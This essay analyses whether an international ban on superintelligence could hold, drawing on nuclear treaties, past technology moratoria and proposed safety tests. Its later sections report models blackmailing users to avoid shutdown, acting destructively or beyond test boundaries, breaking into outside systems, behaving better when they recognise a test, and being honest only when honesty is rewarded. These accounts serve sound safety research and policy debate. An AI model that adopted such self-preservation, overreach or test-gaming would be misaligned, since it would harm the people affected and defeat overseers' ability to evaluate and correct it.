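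Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address the problem in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, given its circumstances, and paired members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join. The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

That is a big difference, and CSIS calls it the most credible statistical answer so far. But the method can match countries only on what researchers can observe, which excludes secret ambitions. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such a hidden factor would have to be quite strong to reverse their result. So the treaty probably did hold some countries back, though no one knows by how much.

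If the favourable estimate applied to 180 members, about two of them would still be pursuing a bomb in a typical year, compared with about twelve if none had joined. Preventing ten of twelve nuclear weapons programmes would be a major diplomatic success, but two remaining programmes could defeat the purpose of a superintelligence ban.

### Why one violator matters more

*Our WMD treaties are working* calls the nuclear, biological and chemical treaties effective at curbing the spread and use of these weapons. That is right by the usual standard, which counts a weapons treaty as a success if far fewer countries have or use the weapon than would have without the treaty. North Korea's nuclear weapons are dangerous, but other countries can deter their use, and North Korea hasn't conquered anyone with them.

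People who fear superintelligence apply a different standard. Scher and colleagues write that a halt "must extend to all countries", because otherwise the less cautious ones will carry on. A ban that stops 189 out of 190 countries would fail if the remaining one built a superintelligence that escaped control or let its owner dominate everyone else.

The older treaties do very badly by that standard, which counts countries that never joined:

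| Ban | First country to do the forbidden thing afterwards | Time the ban had held |
|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric nuclear tests (1963) | China or France, outside the treaty | About a year |
| New nuclear-armed countries (1970) | India, outside the treaty | 4 years |
| Germ weapons (1975) | Soviet Union, a member | None |
| Chemical weapons (1997) | Syria, then outside the convention | None |

This comparison is harsh in some ways. Syria and the Soviet Union already knew how to make the weapons, while nobody has yet built a superintelligence. The NPT also included no plan for stopping India, whereas the draft superintelligence treaty would let its members sabotage or bomb an illegal project wherever it was.

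The nuclear record looks worse when we count the violations that were stopped in time. Iraq, Libya, Syria and North Korea all pursued nuclear weapons in secret while they were members of the NPT. Israeli aircraft destroyed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and after the 1991 war inspectors dismantled what Iraq had built since the air strike. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 under pressure. Only North Korea got a bomb. It took air strikes and a war to limit violators to one success in four attempts, which is still far too many if one is enough to end the world.

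Some experts think comparing AI governance to nuclear non-proliferation does harm. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular industries. That is a reasonable objection to treating all AI like plutonium, but it has less force against a ban on superintelligence alone, because no set of industry rules would help if the people who fear superintelligence are right. The point about expectations still holds, because the number of nuclear-armed countries rose from six to nine under the treaty that campaigners would cite as a precedent.

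### A weapon that would destroy its maker

One large reason to expect a superintelligence ban to do better than these treaties is that cheating could be more dangerous for the cheater. A nuclear bomb built in secret does nothing until somebody uses it, but a country that secretly builds a superintelligence it can't control might be among the first victims. If governments believed that, they would have much less reason to cheat. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join for roughly this reason, once they understand the risks.

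The belief needn't be certain. Say a government thinks there is a probability q that a superintelligence would destroy it, and otherwise expects a gain G. If it counts its own destruction as a loss L, cheating looks worthwhile only when

(1 − q) × G > q × L

which means q < G / (G + L). A government that thought destruction ten times as bad as success was good would hold back at any risk above 1 in 11, or about 9%.

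The people building AI today don't seem to behave like this. Scher and colleagues note that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10% to 25%, yet his company is still a leader in the race. Elon Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation and runs an AI company too. But Musk has indicated that he takes part because others would build superintelligence without him. If the danger is coming anyway, someone who stays out gives up the gain and barely reduces the risk. A ban would remove that excuse only if people trusted it to last.

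The Soviet biological weapons programme is also a bad sign for a superintelligence ban. Its scientists turned smallpox into a weapon, although the disease spreads from person to person and could have come back to Soviet cities. Their government had vaccines and presumably thought it could manage the danger. A government that broke a superintelligence ban would probably expect its alignment team to manage the danger too.

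Another difficulty is that even if nine of the ten capable governments are terrified, the tenth has a reason to cheat if it thinks its researchers have solved the problem. As more countries become capable, it becomes more likely that one of them will be badly overconfident. The deterrent also depends on the fear of losing control. A ruler who was confident that a superintelligence would obey would see it as the best weapon in history, and that confidence would become more reasonable as alignment research progressed during the ban.

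The belief could also weaken over time. Finland's parliament voted to leave the Mine Ban Treaty after only 13 years of membership, even though Finns still remembered what mines do to people. People living under a superintelligence ban would have no such experience to remember.

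## What happened to technology bans that could be lifted

Governments and scientists have also restricted civilian technologies, often with some idea of when the restrictions would end. We can learn more from these cases than from arms treaties about what happens once people start claiming that it is time to lift a ban. A few restrictions ended roughly as planned, while others outlived their original purpose or did not hold once the technology arrived.

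| Restriction | What would end or change it | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments (1974) | Better knowledge of the hazards, or good containment | Scientists, then a US funding agency | Mostly lifted by 1976 |
| US gain-of-function funding (2014) | A new government policy | US government | Lifted in 2017, halted again in 2025 |
| Commercial whaling (1982) | A review by 1990 | Three-quarters of voting governments | Still in force |
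| Heritable genome editing (2015) | Safety and "broad societal consensus" | Nobody in particular | Broken in 2018, still contested |
| Embryo research past 14 days (Britain, 1990) | Nothing stated | Parliament | Still law in 2025, under pressure |
| German nuclear reactors (2011) | Three months and a safety review | German parliament | Became a permanent phase-out |
| Supersonic flight over the US (1973) | Nothing stated | Aviation regulator and president | President ordered its repeal in 2025 |
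| Antarctic mining (1991) | A binding set of mining rules | Treaty governments | Still in force |

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA. They usually grew it in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxin genes or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The pause would last until researchers had better evaluated the hazards "or until adequate methods are developed" for stopping the molecules from spreading.

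The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments was meant to last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or found ways to contain them. When about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, they still didn't know how dangerous the experiments were. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) says that evaluating the hazards had proved "extremely difficult". But the participants had made a lot of progress on containment. They had realised that they could breed bacteria that barely survive outside a laboratory, and they expected this to make the work safer by many orders of magnitude.

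Most of them therefore agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. They continued to defer a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded the great majority of this research in the United States, issued detailed guidelines in July 1976. For some experiments, scientists had to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The same history reports that all scientists observed the moratorium and a few years of experience showed the dangers to be minimal.

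The moratorium ended after seven months for most experiments, but the guidelines that followed have been in place for half a century. NIH did not publish a draft to replace them until August 2026, in its *Request for Comment* (2026).

Most of the people who decided to end the moratorium wanted to do the experiments. Two of the letter's eleven signatories, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had developed the basic technique, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The people who ended the moratorium seem to have been right about the danger, but this doesn't show that researchers are good judges of their own field.

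The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, didn't want to leave the decision to scientists. In July 1976 it asked Harvard and MIT to halt the riskier recombinant DNA experiments for three months, and it appointed a panel of residents who did no such research. The panel questioned scientists on both sides for months, then recommended letting the work go ahead with some extra safeguards, much the same conclusion that scientists had reached more quickly at Asilomar. The council agreed in February 1977.

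### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give a virus or other pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, so that scientists can learn how it might evolve. In January 2012, after two teams had made a bird flu virus able to spread through the air between ferrets, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause that ended up lasting a year.

A longer halt began in October 2014, after accidents at American government laboratories. The U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. Funding would resume once a "robust and broad deliberative process" had led to a new policy. Officials allowed six months for the deliberation and three for writing the policy.

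The US pause on funding gain-of-function research lasted three years and two months. An agency head could exempt urgent research, and NPR reported that 10 of the 21 projects affected had received exemptions by the end. In December 2017 the health department adopted a framework under which its own panel reviews risky proposals before the department funds them. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause the same day.

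This condition required only that the new policy exist, so anyone could check whether the government had met it. But officials could meet it without finding out whether any of the experiments were safe. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, the virologist Yoshihiro Kawaoka, whose bird flu work had helped start the dispute, said his team would propose experiments it couldn't do during the pause.

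The Covid pandemic then made many Americans suspect that such research had killed millions of people, though scientists still dispute where the virus came from. In May 2025 Donald Trump ordered a new suspension. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) gave officials 120 days to write another policy and set the suspension to last "at least until" they completed it.

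That deadline passed in September 2025, but the suspension continued. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026, keeps it in place until agencies have issued guidance and set up new review mechanisms. One passage sets a deadline of 120 days for the guidance and another sets 180, so it is due in either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027.

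Some research no longer has a way out of the ban. The government now refuses to fund work that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, if the consequences for society could be serious. Officials must review the policy at least every four years, but the prohibition continues unless they change it. An independent body can approve borderline projects if it finds that they fall outside the definition. Privately funded laboratories can continue the work, though not at institutions that fear losing their federal grants.

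The definition is broad enough to worry people who wanted tighter rules. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long argued for them, said the policy could prove either too lax or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), published by the Chinese news site Huxiu. The article adds that 40 projects halted in 2025 will stay halted. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology said the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

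In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett wrote that governments either lift moratoria quickly or turn them into indefinite bans. He put the 2014 pause in the first group, but it has since become close to an indefinite ban. The government had lifted the pause on procedural grounds without resolving the argument about danger, so a new administration could reopen that argument at any time.

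### Commercial whaling

The governments that regulate whaling through the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 in 1982 for a moratorium on commercial hunting. Over the previous decades, whalers had hunted one species after another close to extinction. The commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* set catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season "and thereafter". The commission would keep the decision under review, using the best scientific advice. It would assess the effects on whale stocks "by 1990 at the latest" and then consider setting other limits.

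Morishita and Goodman (2011) argue in *The IWC moratorium on commercial whaling was not a value judgment* that nobody intended the ban to be permanent. Morishita is not neutral, since he has represented Japan at the International Whaling Commission (IWC), but the text of the moratorium supports their argument.

By the early 1990s the commission's scientists had a formula for setting safe catch limits from past catches and surveys of whale numbers. It allows no hunting of a stock that is below 54% of its natural size. The scientists had tested it in simulations of a century of hunting, including some in which the surveys were badly wrong. In 1993 the commission declined to adopt it despite the scientists' unanimous advice, and the chairman of the scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned. Governments accepted the formula a year later but refused to use it without a system of inspectors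 and observers, which they never agreed on.

The voting rule then kept the ban in place, because any change to the catch limits needs three-quarters of the votes cast. In 2006 governments that favoured whaling won a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary, but the vote was 33 to 32, far short of the majority needed to end it. In 2018 Japan proposed to restart some commercial hunting and lost by 41 to 27. If the 1982 text had made the zero limits expire in 1990, governments opposed to whaling would have needed three-quarters of the votes to renew them.

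Many governments had also changed their reasons for supporting the moratorium. They had voted for it because stocks were collapsing, but some came to think that killing whales was wrong however many there were, an objection that no survey of whale numbers could address. A proposed ten-year interim deal (International Whaling Commission, 2010) was meant to settle the dispute, but members could not agree on it.

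The whaling moratorium never bound every country. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* records that Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected in time, and the convention exempts members from changes they object to. Norway used its exemption to resume commercial whaling in 1993. Japan gave up its objection under American pressure, continued to hunt under an exception for scientific research, and left the commission in 2019. Whale catches still fell enormously and several species have recovered, so the ban did what most of its early supporters wanted and failed only as a temporary measure.

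### Gene-edited babies

Editing an embryo's genes changes every cell of the resulting child, who may pass the changes on. In December 2015 the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on the subject, chaired by David Baltimore, who had signed the letter on recombinant DNA 41 years earlier. The organisers said it would be irresponsible to create such children until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. These two conditions are much like those in the Statement on Superintelligence.

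They didn't say which society had to reach a consensus, or who would judge whether it had. Scientists soon began to reword the condition. In 2017 a committee of the American academies wrote that trials might be permissible for serious diseases if parents had no reasonable alternative. It asked for continuing public participation but didn't require consensus.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born later. His experiment met neither of the 2015 conditions. He hadn't reproduced the natural mutation that protects some people, and doctors already had a simpler way for a man with HIV to father uninfected children. The hospital that had supposedly given ethical approval denied doing so. A Chinese court sent He to prison for three years, and China later made implanting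 edited embryos a crime.

If one violation counts as failure, as it would with superintelligence, the restriction failed after three years. It held up better as a norm, since nobody is known to have produced another gene-edited child after 2019.

Scientists disagreed about how to respond to the births. The organisers of a second summit, under way when He presented his work, condemned him but said it was time to define a path towards proper trials. A few months later Eric Lander, Paul Berg and 16 others called in *Nature* for a worldwide moratorium of perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself. An international commission concluded in 2020 that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists could make precise changes reliably, and left the question of public acceptance to individual countries. In 2023 the organisers of a third summit called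 the practice "unacceptable at this time".

In May 2025 three organisations from the gene therapy field, including the industry's own trade association, asked for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing. The trade association had good reason to fear that a scandal over gene-edited babies would hurt treatments for living patients. Investors were also funding companies such as Preventive, a San Francisco start-up that wants to develop embryo editing and says it won't proceed until it has shown the method to be safe. A company may therefore end up producing the evidence for the safety condition, and nobody has offered to measure whether there is a consensus.

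In December 2015, the US Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application for a trial with edited embryos. The ban is a clause in the annual spending bill, so it expires each year unless Congress renews it, which it has done many times. Renewal takes little effort because few voters or companies have objected so far.

### The fourteen-day limit

In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists stop growing human embryos in the laboratory after 14 days. At about that point the embryo can no longer split into twins, and the first sign of a body axis appears. Parliament made the limit law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it by law or guideline. The British law sets no conditions for changing the limit.

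For 26 years the 14-day limit on growing human embryos barely restricted researchers, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for that long. In 2016 teams in Britain and the United States grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and destroyed them to comply with the rule. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed longer experiments from its list of forbidden work and said that review committees could consider them case by case, where the law allowed. In 2024 Britain's fertility regulator recommended a limit of 28 days. As of 2025 Parliament hadn't acted on the advice.

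Warnock's committee wanted a precise number so that the public could trust scientists to keep to it, and scientists did. But the rule's first 26 years are very weak evidence of its strength, because scientists were not yet able to break it, and pressure to change it began almost as soon as they were.

### Germany's three months

The reactors at Fukushima in Japan began to melt down on 11 March 2011. Three days later Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended a recent law extending the lives of Germany's reactors, and the government soon ordered the seven oldest to shut down for a safety review. The moratorium was to last three months.

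Merkel asked two groups for advice. The reactor safety commission, made up of technical experts, reported in May that German plants were fairly robust and that there was no reason to close them at once. An ethics commission of academics, clergy and politicians recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade. In June parliament voted 513 to 79 to do that. The reactors Merkel had shut down never restarted, and Germany's last three closed in April 2023.

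Barnett treats this as a temporary pause that became permanent, but it is a somewhat weaker example than it looks, because a previous government had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power by the early 2020s. Merkel's coalition had loosened that law only in the autumn of 2010, and the 2011 vote largely restored the older plan. Nuclear power had also been unpopular in the country for years, and the Greens had just won control of a large state that had long been conservative.

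The case does show that an expiry date guarantees little. The moratorium ended on schedule, but the government had used its three months to prepare a permanent law, and the technical review meant to inform the decision had very little effect on it.

### Supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 the American aviation regulator produced more than 1,200 booms over Oklahoma City to see how residents would react, and by the end about a quarter said they could never get used to the noise. In 1973 the regulator banned civilian supersonic flights over the United States, except for specially authorised tests.

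The rule included no condition for lifting it. It limited speed rather than the noise people complained about, so even a silent supersonic airliner would have been illegal. For decades this hardly mattered, because the Concorde used so much fuel that only two airlines ever flew it regularly.

In January 2025 the American company Boom flew a small test aircraft faster than sound without a boom audible on the ground. In June Donald Trump ordered the regulator to repeal the 1973 speed limit within 180 days and to write a noise standard for supersonic aircraft. Such a standard would allow aircraft that were quiet enough, which is the kind of exit condition the 1973 rule lacked. The order came 52 years after the rule, and only once a company had a product to sell and the president was sympathetic. The ban may have lasted so long partly because it discouraged companies from designing quieter aircraft.

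### Antarctic mining after 2048

In 1988 the Antarctic Treaty countries agreed on a convention that would have allowed mining with permission, but Australia and France refused to ratify it. In 1991 the treaty countries signed the Madrid Protocol instead. Article 7 of the protocol bans any activity relating to mineral resources, except scientific research. The protocol came into force in January 1998.

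Journalists often write that the ban expires in 2048. It doesn't. Until then, the countries with voting rights under the treaty can change the protocol only by unanimous agreement. From January 2048 any of them can call a conference, where an amendment would need:

- the support of a majority of the parties, including three-quarters of the 26 countries that had voting rights in 1991
- ratification by three-quarters of the countries with voting rights, including all 26
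- for mining, a binding set of rules already in force to decide whether any project is acceptable

Any one of the 26 countries could therefore still block mining after 2048. The United States insisted that a country be able to leave the protocol, with two years' notice, if an amendment passes at the conference but hasn't come into force within three years. The earliest a country could leave this way would be about 2053.

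The Antarctic mining ban has the most carefully worded exit clause of these cases. The ban continues if governments do nothing, and they can't lift it until rules for mining are in place. But nobody has tested the clause, because mining under kilometres of ice, or at sea among icebergs, would currently cost far more than the minerals are worth. That could change if oil there becomes worth extracting. Russian ships have surveyed the seabed around Antarctica for signs of oil, though Russia says this is scientific research.

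### Bans on things few people wanted

*Paths Untaken* (2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, lists many technologies that people gave up or held back. Maas argues that most of us underestimate how often societies have done this, partly because a technology nobody built leaves few traces in the history books. His examples are a good reply to the claim that people always build whatever they can.

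AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which people could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harm to others. Its examples include nuclear power and experiments with cooling the climate. The researchers find cases by brainstorming, asking around and choosing the promising ones. This is a sensible way to learn whether restraint is possible, but it leaves out cases where restraint failed, so it can't be used to estimate a success rate or how likely a particular ban is to last.

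Mixing easy bans with hard ones can mislead badly. Imagine 100 bans. Seventy cover things that hardly anyone wants, and each has a 0.2% chance of ending in any year. The other thirty cover things that many people badly want, and their chance is 5%. After 40 years the number still standing is

70 × 0.998⁴⁰ + 30 × 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 65 + 4 = 69

A historian who counted technology bans would report that 69% last 40 years, but the true figure for bans on things people badly wanted is 13%.

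Most of the long-lived bans in this section seem to belong to the easy group. Antarctic mining doesn't pay, airlines had little use for supersonic aircraft, and parents who want to avoid passing on a disease can usually choose among embryos instead of editing them. Whaling is a partial exception, but the countries keenest to hunt whales mostly kept doing so. Scientists and investors wanted recombinant DNA more than any other technology in this section, and the pause on most of that work ended within seven months.

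There is also a bias in the other direction. People tend to write an exit condition into a ban when they already expect to lift it, so the quick endings partly reflect what those people wanted from the start. The biologists of 1974 were trying to make their experiments safe enough to do, while many campaigners against superintelligence are in no hurry to see a ban on it lifted.

A ban can also keep demand for a technology low by stopping an industry from forming, which may have happened with supersonic aircraft and may be happening with embryo editing. It is too late for a ban to do this to AI in general, because the companies trying to build superintelligence already have more than a billion customers for their existing products.

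### Which wordings worked

The 1974 letter worked best. It named particular experiments, offered two ways to satisfy its condition, and asked for a meeting early the following year to discuss next steps. The second way was open to researchers if they could invent something, and they did. The 2014 funding pause also ended as its text described, but it took more than three times as long as planned, and the settlement that followed lasted less than eight years.

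The whaling text obliged governments to review the ban but not to act on the result. No finding could end the moratorium by itself, so both sides could say they were following the text while they argued about something else. The 2015 wording on genome editing gave scientists a clear reason to condemn He Jiankui afterwards, but a more careful scientist could not have used it to decide when to start. Later expert committees found it easier to drop the demand for consensus, or pass it to others, than to define it.

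The two numerical limits, 14 days and the speed of sound, were the simplest to obey and lasted for decades. Both were proxies for something harder to measure, and people challenged both once the technology had changed. A limit on training compute is the same kind of rule, but it would go out of date much sooner.

Supporters of a conditional ban on superintelligence want it lifted only after someone has shown that the technology is safe. None of the bans in these cases ended that way. The biologists found a way to contain a danger they couldn't yet measure, the health department adopted a review procedure, and Trump ordered the end of the supersonic ban before there was a noise standard to replace it.

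## What a safety milestone would have to show

A ban meant to end once superintelligence is safe needs a test of whether it is safe. A usable test would specify the system, the conditions it will run in, the harm it must not cause, and the largest acceptable chance of that harm. The test would also have to work before anyone builds a superintelligence, so the evidence would have to come from theory or from weaker systems.

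### Mathematical proof

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that people should run powerful AI only if it comes with a proof that it meets stated requirements. Finding the proof might take an AI that is better at mathematics than any human, but a short program can check it, so nobody would have to trust that AI.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out what such a guarantee needs:

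- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states exactly which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which supplies a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right

The guarantee could also be a limit on probability, such as a chance of serious harm below one in a million a year.

AI has become very good at the proof itself. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Fable 5.2 had taken 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, or put it into a form that a computer can check line by line. But the theorem takes one line to state: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Everyone agrees what that means, whereas "does not harm people" still has no exact statement. Dalrymple and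 colleagues point to some formal theories of harm and causation, but accept that neither is easy to formalise in general. An AI could draft a specification, but people would still have to judge whether it captured what they meant.

The world model can also be wrong. In 2014 researchers showed that a program could alter data it had no permission to touch by reading neighbouring rows of a memory chip very fast. A proof that the software was secure would have assumed that memory keeps what programs store in it, so the attack would have worked even if the proof was valid. A superintelligence might know many such tricks.

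No developer appears to have such a guarantee for a leading general-purpose model. Narrower systems are more promising. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes research on rewriting what a model has learned as ordinary code that a computer can verify. It notes that a physicist could write down how to steer a rocket, but not how they recognise their own mother. People probably can't write down a method for general judgement either.

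### Reading a model's aims

If researchers could see what a model was trying to achieve, they would rely less on its behaviour to judge its safety. They look for patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to particular ideas, then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the behaviour changes. A milestone might require them to find every aim that affects a model's actions and predict from those aims what it will do in new situations.

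Current methods fall well short of that, though they can detect some thoughts. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goals. The model's internal activity indicated that it knew these actions were transgressive, but did not show why it took them anyway.

One way to test methods for finding a model's hidden aims is to train a model to have one and ask someone else to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), and three of four teams found the aim. The fourth could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data.

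However, a planted aim is one that a person thought of and could describe. A superintelligence might pursue something that matches no human idea, or form a new aim once it had options that no earlier model had. Developers could also fool themselves by training a model until the worrying patterns disappeared, which might only teach it to think in ways their tools miss.

### A record of solved problems

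MIRI's first condition for lifting its treaty is a years-long record of solving alignment problems. That record should measure whether a fix still works in the next, more capable model, including in situations nobody trained it for. A count of solved problems would be easy to inflate by choosing easy ones.

Models' safety record so far is poor. In 2025 researchers found that models from several companies would blackmail a user in a simulation to avoid being shut down. A follow-up a year later by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described four more kinds of failure, including covertly changing code and helping users commit fraud. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network and left the model connected to the internet. In 9 of 43 runs it did things outside the test that affected real people and organisations,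 according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Newer models behaved better in testing, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models noticing that they were being tested. If the models had noticed, a problem would be recorded as solved when it hadn't been.

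### What a passed test is worth

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, a model would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the models from each of the three big American developers, the newest did best. The study measured whether models can spot a test when asked, not whether they act on it.

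Some models may now behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. The pseudonymous writer peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, then added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of AI behaviour. With that line added, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. These are very tentative results from a single task. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise.

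Anthropic looked inside Mythos 5.2 and linked awareness of being tested to a particular choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for another recent model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no indication of whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse.

A better experiment changes what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to break a promise to a supervisor or leave a task unfinished. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training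 run without safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was honest mainly when it predicted that honesty would score well. In an ordinary honesty test, it would look the same as a model that was honest regardless of score.

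A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose we start out thinking that a model is equally likely to have good or bad aims. Models with good aims always pass. A share r of the bad ones recognise every test and always pass, and the rest pass each test 20% of the time. After n passes, the chance that the model has good aims is

1 / (1 + r + (1 − r) × 0.2ⁿ)

If no bad model can recognise tests, passing one test raises the chance that a model is safe from 50% to 83%, and passing five raises it above 99.9%. If half of the bad models can recognise tests, passing one raises the chance to 63%, and passing more can't raise it above 67%.

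Failing a test is usually more informative than passing one, but models can also misbehave because they think the situation isn't real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but the models were connected to the internet by mistake.

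### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). A milestone could require a safety case that the total risk is below a stated limit. Developers could combine evidence from proofs, tests and interpretability, and critics could challenge any step of the argument.

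Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes close to this. It argues from eight claims that the risk from misaligned models is low. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they probably can't evade the company's monitoring without leaving traces. Several later claims depend heavily on the first because they treat the absence of observed sabotage as evidence of safety. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be wrong about covert capabilities and that a model's abilities or tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Both limitations would matter far more for a superintelligence.

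Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers mostly base their safety arguments on tests of finished models. Aircraft are safe because engineers make careful decisions throughout the design, and flight tests are only one part of the argument that they are safe. When a developer writes the safety case at the end to justify a decision, it can become a rubber stamp, which safety engineers call "paper safety".

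An AI safety case can also reach a sound conclusion from weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". Even a careful safety case covers only the dangers its writers thought of.

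### Risk limits in nuclear power, aviation and AI

Other dangerous industries put numbers on acceptable risk.

| Field | Limit or target | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| American nuclear reactors | 1 in 10,000 a year | Damage to one reactor's core |
| British nuclear sites | 1 in 100,000 a year, aiming for 1 in 10 million | An accident that kills 100 people or more |
| Airliners | 1 in a billion per flight hour | Each technical failure that would cause a catastrophe |
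| AI, as Stuart Russell has suggested | About 1 in 100 million a year | Human extinction |

Russell's figure is lenient by nuclear standards. If the British upper limit shrank in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for killing eight billion people would be about 1 in 8 trillion a year. Present estimates of the risk are far above both limits. Amodei's lower figure of a 10% chance of catastrophe, spread over ten years, is about 1% a year, or a million times Russell's limit.

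AI companies mostly describe risk in words rather than numbers. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from the company's models "very low, but not fully negligible". After the hacking incidents, Anthropic raised its rating of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment to "low rather than very low". The change shows that evidence can affect the rating, but a regulator couldn't compare "low" with 1 in 100 million.

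Regulators based the aviation limit on experience. They started from a rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Roughly a tenth of those accidents came from failures of the aircraft's systems, and regulators divided that tenth among an assumed hundred possible failures. Superintelligence has no accident record. By the rule of three, it would take 300 million years without a disaster to show from experience alone that a yearly risk was below 1 in 100 million.

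Engineers work around this by multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards. Four safeguards that each fail once in 100 times would all fail together once in 100 million, provided the failures were independent. But a superintelligence that could fool one monitor might well fool the others. If there were even a 1 in 1,000 chance that it could defeat all four at once, the total risk would be at least 1 in 1,000.

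*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommended using risk limits mainly to help decide which capabilities need which precautions, because estimates of the risk itself are still unreliable. That is sensible for present models, but it doesn't establish when a ban could end.

### Expert consensus

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for broad scientific agreement, which a survey could easily measure. The Singapore Consensus shows that researchers can agree on what to study, but they don't agree that the technology is safe. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task.

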